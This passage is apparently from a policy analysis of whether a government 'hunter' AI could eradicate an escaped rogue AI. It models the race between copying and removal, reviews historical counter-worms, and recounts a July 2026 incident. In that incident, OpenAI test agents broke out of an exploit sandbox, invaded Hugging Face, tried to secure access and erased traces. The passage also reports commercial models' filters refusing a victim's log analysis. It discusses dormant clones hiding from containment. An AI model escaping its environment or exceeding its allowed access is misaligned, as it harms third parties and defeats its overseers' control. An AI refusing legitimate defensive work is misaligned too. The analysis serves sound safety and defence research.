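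AISI concludes that the leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This range slightly understates the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than a closed model that was seven months older and not itself at the frontier. Other estimates are similar. The AI safety research firm Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry, of the research institute Epoch AI, puts the lag at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

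Models released a few months apart can differ greatly in capability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described the institute's hardest simulated network so far. OpenAI's July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at it. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. If an escaped model predated a jump like that, a frontier hunter could get into systems that the escaped model could not.

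Frontier models also do better in direct comparisons. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 soon after its release in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate test with 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

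The newer GLM-5.3 did better when Anthropic ran it on the same set of flaws. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports 50 complete attacks in 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer and was arguing that the model's release was dangerous, but a lag of about four months on one test is within AISI's range. GLM-5.3 did less well on long attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model completed three of the security firm Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. This was still Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

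A frontier hunter would therefore be more skilled than an escaped open-weight model, at least for now. But Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to reach the level of the Zero Energy results during 2027, according to Diario TI. A government that built a hunter and then left it unused for a year could find that freely available models had caught up.

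An escaped frontier model is a harder opponent. The hunter might be no more capable than the escaped model, and would probably be less capable if that model were unreleased. But the model would first have to steal its own weights, and it would probably need more hardware than a small open-weight model, which would leave it fewer places to hide.

### Which side has to break in

Defending computers is usually harder than attacking them, because the defender must close every gap and the attacker needs only one. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) call this the "many-to-one" problem and consider it central to whether defensive AI can stop hostile AI.

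In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in software. In the final, whose results came out in August 2025, the systems together found 54 of 70 flaws (77%) and repaired 43, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. A year earlier, the teams had found 37%. An attacker might have needed only one of the 27 flaws left unrepaired in the final.

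A hunt partly reverses these roles. Once a rogue AI has taken over a machine, it is the defender there and the hunter is the attacker. The hunter has to find a way in, unless the owner or hosting company gives it access, but one flaw that the rogue AI has overlooked is enough. The rogue AI also has to keep the hunter out without alerting the machine's owner. Changing passwords and closing connections would help block the hunter, but might also lock out the owner and lead them to investigate.

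Breaking into Zero Energy is a rough stand-in for breaking into a machine that a rogue AI has fortified. Zero Energy imitates a research company's network, with protected administrator accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches individual machines for attacks. AISI planted no way in, and the NCSC found no complete path to the target when it reviewed the design. The models had no login details and had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two successful models, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed.

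The exercise was easier than a real hunt would be because the protective software was automatic and no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also let the models start further inside the network than the researchers intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh cautions that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. A rogue AI might act as its own security team. If it noticed the hunter early enough, it could copy itself to another machine before losing the first one.

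Neither DARPA's contest nor Zero Energy pitted an AI attacker against an AI defender that could respond. They show that AI systems are good at finding ways to break in and fairly good at repairing flaws before an attack, but they don't show which side would win if both were trying to control the same machine.

The hunter is at a disadvantage when the rogue AI has many copies. It has to clear every machine, because the rogue AI survives if even one copy remains.

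The law also puts a defensive AI at a disadvantage. otto.barten and Martin point out that a rogue AI can break into servers and hire people with stolen money, while the humans responsible for a defensive AI would be liable if it did the same. They suggest that the law may not allow LeCun's good AI to stop the bad one. An AI working for a private security company would have few legal options outside its clients' servers, and a police AI would have to wait for a crime and stay within its own country. An army or secret service could reach further, but would risk escalation if another state found out.

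But a lawful hunter also has advantages that a fugitive lacks, including money, staff, public credibility and help from the authorities. These matter most where the copies run on servers rented from large companies, which can search their own machines without hacking, and least where the copies run on neglected machines in countries that refuse to help.

### Control against power

Vermeer doubts that a hunter could be both strong enough to win and safely under control, because a rogue AI presumably acts with full independence and a hunter without that independence might be unable to compete. He considers pairing the hunter with "guardrail AI", separate systems that keep it within limits, but worries that they would restrict the hunter so much that it would lose.

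The Zero Energy tests support part of this argument. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the models' cyber abilities in public use, to see what the models could do without them. Operators would likewise have to remove at least some of the usual safeguards from a hunter that has to break into machines.

Vermeer's conflict is real for some controls but much weaker for others. Forbidding a hunter to rewrite its own goals need not make it any worse at hacking. A list of permitted targets would also leave its skill intact, though rogue copies on machines outside the list would survive. Requiring a person to approve each deletion would slow the hunter, and how much that matters depends on how fast the copies are spreading.

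Vermeer also thinks the hunter's advantage in hardware might offset the restraints on it, provided that capability depends in practice on available compute. The rogue AI would probably have to gather hardware from scattered devices and get past their defences to do so, while a hunter could have whole data centres.

Some evidence supports that condition. Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking task that a model completes half the time, counted as the time a human would need. Giving OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex more compute, by raising its budget from two million tokens to ten million, increased that length from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder.

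Extra compute does not always help, however. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger model up to step 11 and then stalled, despite a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Data centres would help a hunter search more persistently and in more places, but they may not help it solve a particular problem that it could not solve already.

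The rogue AI may not need much compute to attack either. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. The median cost of breaking into Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. At that price, a hunter could attack 1,000 networks for about $168,000, which any government could afford. Compute therefore seems more useful for working on many machines at once than for winning any one encounter.

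Data centres could also make the hunter easier to control. A hunter with plenty of compute could keep its weights in one place and send commands to the machines it was clearing, instead of spreading from machine to machine like Vermeer's design. The attack agent caught by Symantec's decoy similarly relied on models running elsewhere. The hunter's operators could then stop the whole hunt by shutting down the model. But the hunter would need a working connection to every machine, and a rogue AI in control of a machine could cut that connection.

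### A race between copying and removal

A simple model shows how these advantages combine. It is an illustration only, and its numbers are assumptions. Let *I* be the number of copies of the rogue AI. The copies multiply at a rate *r*, and the hunter removes them at a rate *h*, so their number changes over time according to this equation:

dI/dt = (r − h)I

The population shrinks only if the removal rate *h* is greater than the growth rate *r*. Suppose that the copies would double every two days if nobody removed them, so *r* is about 0.35 per day. Suppose also that the hunter would halve their number every day if they stopped multiplying, so *h* is about 0.69 per day. With both processes running, the number halves every two days, and a population of 1,000 copies is expected to fall below one after about 20 days.

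A doubling time of two days is consistent with at least one experiment. The worm that Guan and colleagues built copied itself to about 20 machines in seven days, which is one doubling every 1.6 days if it started from a single copy. The agents in the Palisade experiments replicated within an hour, but the researchers had already chosen the agents' targets.

Small changes to the assumptions produce very different outcomes:

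| Assumption | Result, starting from 1,000 copies |
|---|---|
| Removal half-life of 1 day, all copies within reach | Fewer than one expected after about 20 days |
| Removal half-life of 12 hours, all within reach | Fewer than one expected after about 7 days |
| Removal half-life of 2 days, all within reach | The number stays at 1,000 |
| Half-life of 1 day, but the hunter cannot find 10 copies or their descendants | The total falls to about 200 in a week, then returns to about 1,000 by day 13 |
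| Half-life of 1 day, and the hunter cannot find 10 copies but can find their descendants | The total settles at about 20 |

The hunter does not have to delete every copy it finds. The removal rate depends on how quickly it finds copies and how often it succeeds in deleting them. If it finds copies fast enough to give them a half-life of one day when every deletion succeeds, it could fail almost half the time and the population would still shrink. This assumes that a failed attempt only delays removal. A copy that escaped and learned from the attempt would be harder to remove next time.

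A hunter's speed can matter even if it always succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. If those times were the half-lives for removing copies, and searching took no time, the faster model would clear 1,000 copies in about 9 days. The slower one would need about five months, because it would remove copies only slightly faster than new ones were made.

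The model also gives a limit on how much delay human approval can add. With copies doubling every two days, the hunter would stop gaining ground if waiting for approval raised the removal half-life from one day to two. If the copies doubled every week, the hunter would still gain ground despite the same delay. Vermeer's conflict between control and power is therefore sharpest when a rogue AI spreads quickly, and people may have time to supervise the hunter closely if the rogue AI spreads slowly.

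In the equation, removals per day rise with the population, which would require the hunter to work on every copy in parallel. A hunter with a fixed capacity faces a threshold instead. If it can clear 100 machines a day and the copies double every two days, it can eliminate them all only if it starts before there are about 290 copies, because beyond that point they multiply faster than it can delete them. More compute would raise the threshold, and an early start would make it easier to stay below it.

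The hunter also does not have to provide the whole margin. Repairing flaws, cancelling stolen passwords and disconnecting vulnerable servers all reduce *r*, so a slower or more tightly controlled hunter could be enough. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists "countermeasure AI" in the mildest of his three classes of response, alongside closer monitoring and the isolation of individual systems. He also argues that people do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system if they can build defences on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around.

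### The copies nobody finds

In the case with 10 hidden copies, early success could be misleading. The hunter would win nearly every encounter in the first week, and the total number of copies would fall by 80%. An operator who saw only the copies the hunter could find would see their number keep falling after the true total had begun to rise. Doubling the hunter's speed would clear the visible copies sooner but would not affect the hidden ones.

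Some copies might also deliberately stop replicating. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI could leave dormant clones on scattered devices and start again once people relaxed the containment. A dormant copy uses no GPU time and sends no traffic, so it shows few of the signs that would reveal an active one. A search for the model's known weight file might still find it, unless the rogue AI had encrypted the file. The copy would also need something to wake it later, such as a small scheduled program, which a hunter could also look for.

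Stopping the hunter too early would be risky even if no copies were hidden or dormant. In the basic example, the expected number of copies after 20 days is about one. If replication and removal happen at random, there is roughly a 60% chance that none are left at that point. Reaching 99% would take about 31 days, so the operators would have to keep the hunter running, with its access and powers still in place, for more than a week after it seemed almost finished.

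Finding the last copies can therefore matter more than winning each encounter, and it may not depend on hacking skill. Hosting companies can inspect their own servers, network operators can look for unusual traffic, and the developer knows what the model's files look like. With their help, a less skilled hunter might eradicate a rogue AI, while a more skilled one searching alone from the outside would miss a few copies.

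## Earlier programs released to destroy other programs

Since the early 1970s, programmers have written programs that travel through networks and delete other programs. These were far simpler than a hunter AI would be, but their creators faced several of the same problems, such as getting a program to stop at the right time and keeping it from doing more harm than its target.

### Creeper and Reaper

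Bob Thomas of BBN, an American research company, wrote Creeper to show that a program could move by itself between computers on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how Creeper would start printing a file, stop, connect to another machine and carry on running there. Ray Tomlinson made a version that sometimes also copied itself. He then wrote Reaper, which moved through the network looking for copies of Creeper and logged them out.

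In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), Tomlinson recalled realising that a self-copying program with a bug might fail to detect where it had already been and replicate forever. Reaper could prevent this without breaking into any machine, because both programs travelled through a system for sharing computing work that the other machines' operators had allowed BBN to install. Creeper could have visited at most 28 machines, and it caused no unintended problems.

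Even on this tiny network, Reaper "had the problem of knowing when its job was finished". It could keep a list of the machines it had visited, which was enough unless part of the network became disconnected. A hunter AI would have no complete list of machines. When the interviewer asked whether a modern Reaper could clear malicious software from today's networks, Tomlinson said he had thought about it for about 45 seconds and did not consider it practical.

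Shoch and Hupp's own programs show how a well-meant program can get out of hand on a friendly network, though they weren't designed to destroy other programs. At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, the two built "worms" that used idle computers for useful work and added a new machine whenever one dropped out. One night they left a small worm running, and it crashed 100 computers around the building, some of them in locked rooms. They suspected that one copy had been corrupted on the way to a new machine, so that it crashed every computer it reached and kept searching for more. They stopped the worm by sending a network message that made every copy halt, a feature they had built in as a precaution.

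Shoch and Hupp also learned that a broken connection could make a worm grow. If a fault separated the two halves of a two-machine worm, each half would treat the other as dead and recruit a replacement, leaving two worms when the connection returned. Hunters that replace lost partners could multiply in the same way, and a rogue AI could deliberately cut connections to cause this. The Xerox worms became reliable after the researchers added more checks and a separate program that monitored the worms' size. But the researchers could debug the worms on the network where they would run, while a hunter's builders could not use the whole internet for debugging.

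### Blaster and Welchia

Welchia, also called Nachi, is the closest precedent for a hunter released during an outbreak. It targeted Blaster, a worm that infected at least 100,000 Windows computers, according to *The Blaster Worm* (Bailey, Cooke and colleagues, 2005). Blaster exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had already issued a patch. A chronology from NANOG, a group of North American network operators, dates the patch to July 16, 2003, Blaster to August 11 and Welchia to August 18.

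Welchia used the same flaw as Blaster. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reported at the time that it took control of a computer, deleted Blaster if it was there, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. It also scanned the network for more machines to enter. Its author programmed it to delete itself on January 1, 2004, or after 120 days if that came sooner.

Welchia did some of its worst damage on a network that Blaster had not infected, the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet. The network's antivirus software had recognised Blaster but did not recognise Welchia, and the Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 PCs nearly came to a standstill. The network did not crash completely, according to Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003), but many users lost email and internet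 access.

CBS News reports that Welchia also disrupted Air Canada's computers, forcing passengers in Vancouver to check in manually, and affected hundreds or possibly thousands of Kentucky state computers. In September it reached the US State Department, which isolated part of its network to contain it. For nine hours, embassies could not screen visa applicants against a database of nearly 15 million records on known or suspected terrorists and other criminals. In IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, a spokeswoman denies that the worm had infected the screening system. InternetNews' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* reports that the department had detected it in that system.

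Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White Worms Don't Work*, attribute the overload to a faulty scanner that flooded local networks with traffic, whereas Blaster had scanned slowly. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* attributes it to many PCs on the same network downloading the patch at once. A Kentucky official told CBS News that the scans were clogging the state's lines, which supports Weaver and Ellis's explanation, though both causes could have contributed on large networks.

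It is hard to tell how much good Welchia did. It deleted copies of Blaster, but Microsoft said it did not always succeed in installing the patch. A Symantec director told CBS News that Welchia was making it harder for many administrators to clean up after Blaster. Two years later, Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies of Blaster a day, according to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*. Weaver and Ellis doubt that Welchia's author meant well, because it opened a back door on the machines it patched. They think the patch served mainly to keep rivals out.

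Within days of the outbreak, Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, called the Navy's experience "the final nail in the coffin" for the idea of defensive worms. One badly written program is weak evidence for that conclusion, since a slower scanner would probably have prevented much of the flooding. But Welchia's author could not fix the scanner after the worm was released, and a hunter program released in a hurry is likely to contain bugs.

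### Mirai and Hajime

Mirai, which appeared in 2016, took over routers, cameras and other household devices by trying common factory passwords. Its operators used the network of hijacked devices, or botnet, to flood websites with traffic. Hajime, which researchers discovered in October of that year, infected the same kinds of device in the same way. It then blocked several of the network ports through which Mirai and similar worms entered. Researchers found no attack component in Hajime, and it displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be a "white hat", a hacker with good intentions.

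Hajime did not cause disruption like Welchia's, but its protection was temporary. It ran only in the device's memory, so a restart removed both the program and its blocks. The factory password still worked, so the next worm to arrive could take over the device. Hajime's copies also passed files and instructions among themselves without a central server, which made the network hard for anyone else to shut down. Its anonymous author could have sent the devices an attack component at any time, and most of the owners did not know Hajime was there.

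### Worm against worm

None of these targets could adapt to being hunted. Creeper announced itself with a printed message, and Blaster ran under a fixed file name that Welchia could look up. Mirai shut out some rivals, but only in ways its programmers had written in advance. A rogue AI could rename its files, watch the hunter and learn from a failed attempt to remove it, so removing it would probably be harder. The evidence on side effects applies more directly to an AI hunter, because Welchia overloaded networks even though Blaster did not resist it.

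Even a simple worm can keep out a counter-worm by closing the flaw that both use to enter a machine. Weaver and Ellis note that attackers routinely do this because they do not want to lose the machine to someone else. A counter-worm that relies on that flaw can then protect only clean machines, though a hunter AI might find another way into infected ones.

Speed is also a problem, because somebody has to write the counter-worm after the outbreak begins. To save time, Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed in *WORM vs. WORM* a method for turning a captured worm into an anti-worm that removes the original from infected machines. Weaver and Ellis ran a simulation 100 times to test whether even a prompt release would be enough. They assumed 300,000 vulnerable machines and two worms that spread equally fast, with each copy probing 200 addresses a second. The counter-worm started from one machine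 once the hostile worm had infected a set share of the vulnerable machines.

When the counter-worm was released after the hostile worm had infected 0.01% of the machines (30 machines), it saved less than 3% of all the machines in the median run. When it was released after 0.1%, 1% or 10% were infected, it had almost no effect. Even a counter-worm released at the same moment as the hostile one would be expected to save only half the machines.

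These results follow from the fact that two worms growing at the same rate keep the same ratio between them until they run out of machines. If the hostile worm has 30 copies when the counter-worm has one, the counter-worm will end up with about 1 machine in 31, or 3%. Releasing the counter-worm from many machines at once would improve the result. Against the same 30 copies, starting from 30 machines would save about half, and starting from 300 would save about 91%. Weaver and Ellis would reply that an attacker can also start from many machines. However, an agent that has just escaped from one server may not be able to.

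With these settings, the hostile worm doubles about every 50 seconds at first, so it reaches 30 machines in about four minutes. At the pace of the AI worm that Guan and colleagues built, the same growth would take about eight days. A hunter AI would therefore have a much better chance of starting early, if somebody noticed the outbreak.

### Bontchev's objections to "good" viruses

Vesselin Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, had warned of problems like Welchia's in his 1994 paper *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*. The paper sets out 12 objections to such viruses, which he had gathered from members of an online forum about viruses, and groups them as technical, ethical and legal, and psychological. The table adds how each would apply to a hunter AI.

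| Group | Objection to a "good" virus | Application to a hunter AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Its author cannot control where it spreads | Strong if the hunter copies itself, weaker if it runs from a data centre |
| Technical | Security software cannot tell it from a bad virus | Strong, because a hunter breaking in looks like any other intruder |
| Technical | It wastes computing resources | A more intelligent program could slow down on a busy network |
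| Technical | Its author cannot easily fix or recall every copy | Strong if the hunter copies itself |
| Technical | It may stop other programs from working | A more intelligent program could inspect a machine before changing it |
| Technical | A program that does not replicate could do the same job | Strong wherever owners are willing to run a removal tool |
| Ethical and legal | It changes people's data without permission | Strong, and intelligence does not help |
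| Ethical and legal | Its changes may void copyright or support agreements | Applies, but matters little in a catastrophe |
| Ethical and legal | Attackers can modify it to carry harmful code | Stronger than for a virus, because the hunter is a skilled hacker |
| Ethical and legal | It gives irresponsible virus writers an excuse | Governments could describe their own attacks as hunts |
| Psychological | Owners lose trust in their machines | Applies |
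| Psychological | People will reject anything called a virus | Applies, though a different name may help |

Bontchev applied the list to the "anti-virus virus", a self-spreading program that removes other viruses, and found that the idea failed on all 10 technical, ethical and legal points. Some anti-virus viruses already existed. Den_Zuko, for example, removed a virus called Brain and put itself in its place.

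Greater intelligence would help most with compatibility. Welchia restarted every machine it patched, whatever the machine was doing. A hunter AI might recognise that a server controls hospital equipment and postpone the restart, or ask the staff first. But asking also has risks, as in Bontchev's example of a virus that interrupts a hospital computer to request permission and delays a program that a patient's life depends on.

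Intelligence could strengthen some of the other objections. A skilled hunter could evade security software that misidentified it as an attacker, but the owner would then be unable to see what it did. If it misunderstood its limits, it would also be better at bypassing anything that blocked it.

Even a capable hunter needs permission or legal authority to enter somebody's computer. Weaver and Ellis point out that infecting a machine without permission is a serious crime in most countries, whatever the intention. Courts have authorised police to clean up infected machines in some cases, but another country might treat damage from a government's worm as an act of war.

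Bontchev proposed an alternative in which a self-spreading program does nothing until a machine's owner invites it. The machine and the program each prove their identity with digital signatures, and the owner can order the program to delete itself at any time. This would answer most of the objections, and a hosting company could invite a hunter program onto thousands of its servers at once. It would not help with a neglected server whose owner never reads the request to invite the program.

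A simpler boundary rule, such as staying within a list of network addresses, is less reliable. Weaver and Ellis give the example of a worm on a laptop that its owner carries into another organisation. Many organisations use the same ranges of private addresses, so the new network's addresses could match the worm's list, and the worm could start spreading there.

### Hitting the wrong machines

Welchia could identify Blaster by its file name. A hunter AI would have to rely on less certain signs, and even a very accurate test produces many mistakes when infected machines are rare. The following figures are only illustrative.

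Suppose a hunter scans one billion machines, of which 10,000 hold a copy of a rogue AI. Its test detects 99% of the infected machines and wrongly flags 0.01% of the clean ones. It flags 9,900 infected machines and about 100,000 clean ones, so only 9% of the machines it flags are infected. If it deleted whatever it flagged, it would damage about ten clean machines for every copy it removed and still miss 100 copies.

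The result depends heavily on where the hunter looks and how it checks:

| Search | Infected machines flagged | Clean machines flagged | Share of targets that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All one billion machines | 9,900 | about 100,000 | 9% |
| Only 10 million GPU servers, if they hold all the copies | 9,900 | about 1,000 | 91% |
| All machines, with a second independent test of equal accuracy | 9,801 | about 10 | 99.9% |
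| All machines again, after removing the first 9,900 copies | 99 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |

The last row shows why bystanders would be in the most danger at the end of a hunt. The number of copies falls, but the number of false alarms stays the same unless somebody has recorded which machines were clean. The operators would also be under pressure to loosen the test to find the last few copies, and a looser test would produce more false alarms.

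A second test helps most when the two tests make unrelated mistakes. With an open-weight model, both might wrongly flag a customer's legitimate copy. The hunter would need a different kind of evidence, such as who started the program or who pays for the server, which the hosting company is more likely to have.

False alarms could also trigger the release of a counter-worm when there is no worm to hunt. Weaver and Ellis report that the best worm detectors of their time raised a false alarm slightly more than once a day, so a detector that could release a ready-made counter-worm automatically would do so needlessly about once a day.

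## How the July 2026 intrusion by AI agents was found and stopped

In July 2026, Hugging Face's security team used AI to detect a break-in by AI agents and to work out what the agents had done. People removed the agents from the company's own machines, and the team did not send a program after them. Even so, the case is probably the closest there has been to a test of AI against rogue agents, because the intruders were hundreds of skilled agents working together.

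### Five days in July

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program. The agents found an unintended route from the test environment to the internet. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical timeline Hugging Face published on July 27, reconstructs 17,613 of the agents' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) breaks these down by day. The technology blogger Simon Willison lists the later contacts between the two companies in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

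| Date (UTC) | Event | Recovered actions |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | The agents take over an outside sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and use it as a base. | 3,779 |
| July 10 | They look for ways into Hugging Face. | 1,135 |
| July 11 | They enter Hugging Face's production systems and spread to further machines. | 7,677 |
| July 12 | They explore the internal network and the systems that hold source code. | 3,892 |
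| July 13 | They copy out data, try to secure their access and clean up traces. Hugging Face cuts them off. | 1,130 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. OpenAI asks whether the breach affects it too. | – |
| July 19 | OpenAI discovers the agents' attack on its own package store and starts cancelling stolen credentials. | – |
| July 20 | The two companies realise that they are dealing with the same incident. | – |

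The campaign lasted about four and a half days, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. On the busiest day they averaged one action every 11 seconds. Willison notes that the company thinks a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, and that the main difference was speed.

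The agents took little data, given how much access they gained. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the company's report that they opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar set of exercises. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries.

### An alarm at the weekend

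Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from July 16, describes how the company screens the records from its security systems. Software flags anomalies, and a language model then sorts real signs of an attack from the daily noise. Several related signs together revealed the intrusion.

The alarm does not seem to have reached a person quickly. July 11 was a Saturday, and the company did not cut the agents off until Monday. The fixes it lists include paging a responder within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week, which implies that the page that weekend went out late or not at all. The detector may also have been slow, since the disclosure does not say when the first alert came.

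An AI allowed to isolate servers without human approval might have done so on Saturday, but a working pager would have fixed the same problem at much less risk. Hugging Face uses a language model to screen anomalies because most are harmless, and an AI that disconnected production servers would cause an outage every time it mistook a harmless anomaly for an attack.

### Getting the agents out

The security team closed the two weaknesses in the company's dataset processing that had let the agents in. It removed their footholds, rebuilt the affected servers and cancelled the stolen passwords and keys. It also began replacing many other secrets as a precaution and tightened the rules on what may run on its clusters. The company called in outside specialists and reported the attack to the police. The company does not mention any containment step that an AI took by itself.

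Rebuilding a server is cruder than hunting through it for an intruder's changes, but often more reliable, because wiping the machine and reinstalling it from a clean copy also removes changes that a hunter might miss. Replacing passwords as a precaution works in the same way, since nobody has to know which ones the agents took. Both methods require control of the machines, which Hugging Face had but a hunter on a stranger's server would not.

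The attack was also weakening before Hugging Face ended it. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour from OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that many of the agents' runs stopped at about the same time early on July 12, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, but it cannot be credited with most of the fall in activity after July 11.

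### Reading 17,600 actions

After a break-in, defenders need to know which machines the intruder reached and which passwords it saw, because anything they overlook could let it back in. At one minute per action, a single analyst would need more than seven working weeks to read the full record of this attack. Hugging Face gave the job to AI agents built on a language model. They reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, extracted signs that would help recognise the attack elsewhere, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

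The result depended on good logs. According to an extract from *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* posted by skybrian, the company reconstructed the agents' actions from their own logs on a code sandbox. An AI investigator would have much less to work with if a rogue AI erased its logs or kept none on a machine that defenders could reach.

Some press reports credited the AI with more than this. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* quotes Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, who told CNBC that the company had used the model to contain the attack very quickly. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) says the model was used after the security team had contained the intrusion. The company's disclosure fits the second account better, because it describes the model only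 as a tool for analysing logs. The list of exposed credentials may have helped the team decide what to cancel and rebuild, so Jernite's remark could still be accurate.

### Why the commercial models refused

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) mentions a model from an unnamed American company, and Jernite later said the team had tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, among others. The logs contained real attack commands and code for exploiting flaws. The providers' safety filters could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one, so they blocked the requests. Jernite also said the commercial models were slower and more expensive.

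The filters had little basis for distinguishing a victim from a criminal, since a request to explain how a piece of attack code works looks the same from either. A provider could check a defender's identity and relax the filters for that customer, but it would need to do so before an incident because a victim cannot wait for approval during one. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It advises other defenders to choose and test a model that they can run themselves.

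The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. It ran the model on its own machines, so no outside provider could block the requests and the stolen passwords in the logs stayed inside the company's systems. The security training organisation SANS gives similar reasons for running models locally during an investigation, and adds that commercial services limit how much data a customer can submit in a given time.

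Not every victim could do the same. GLM-5.2 is a large model, with 744 billion parameters according to Forkast, and Hugging Face already had suitable hardware and staff who knew how to run such models. A hospital or a small firm would probably have to use a weaker model or rely on a security company that had already prepared a model.

### A weaker model on the defending side

The intruders ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, then among OpenAI's most powerful, and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model, which was the main one in the attack. The AI commentator Zvi, in *AI #174*, considered the defenders' model, GLM-5.2, the best open model when it came out, but it was months behind the closed models at hacking in the AI Security Institute's tests. It was therefore weaker than the attackers' at the skill that would matter most in a direct contest.

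GLM-5.2 only had to explain commands that the agents had already run, so it was not in a direct contest with them. Recognising what an attack did is usually easier than inventing it, and the record of the commands did not change when GLM-5.2 read it. The defenders also had lawful access and knew their own network. A weaker model might not be enough for a hunter that had to break into a machine controlled by the same agents.

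The METR and Redwood investigators were in a similar position. They could not query the unreleased model, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse its behaviour, although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had also been in the tests. The Code reproduces a thread in which one investigator says they had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the AIs they used. That judgement was reasonable for a model reading old transcripts, but it would be harder to defend for a model sent to delete running copies of itself.

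### Nine days to find the source

Hugging Face removed the agents without knowing whose they were. When it disclosed the attack on July 16, it could not say whether the agents ran on a commercial model tricked into misbehaving or on an open-weight model without restrictions. OpenAI also did not know that its agents were responsible.

The companies connected the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents largely by accident. On July 19, OpenAI was investigating the attack on its own package store and linked it to the agents in the hacking exercises. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found during the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised that its agents had carried out the break-in. This was nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems and seven days after Hugging Face shut them out.

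OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point, but it did not know that it needed to. Hugging Face had protected itself, but this did not end the wider incident. After July 13, the agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own infrastructure, according to an OpenAI account that Wijk and colleagues cite but did not investigate.

Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. A government that had released a hunter on July 14 would have had to guess where the agents came from. It might have sent the hunter into the wrong country's networks while the people who could stop the attack still didn't know about it.

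### About 700 of some 1,200 agents

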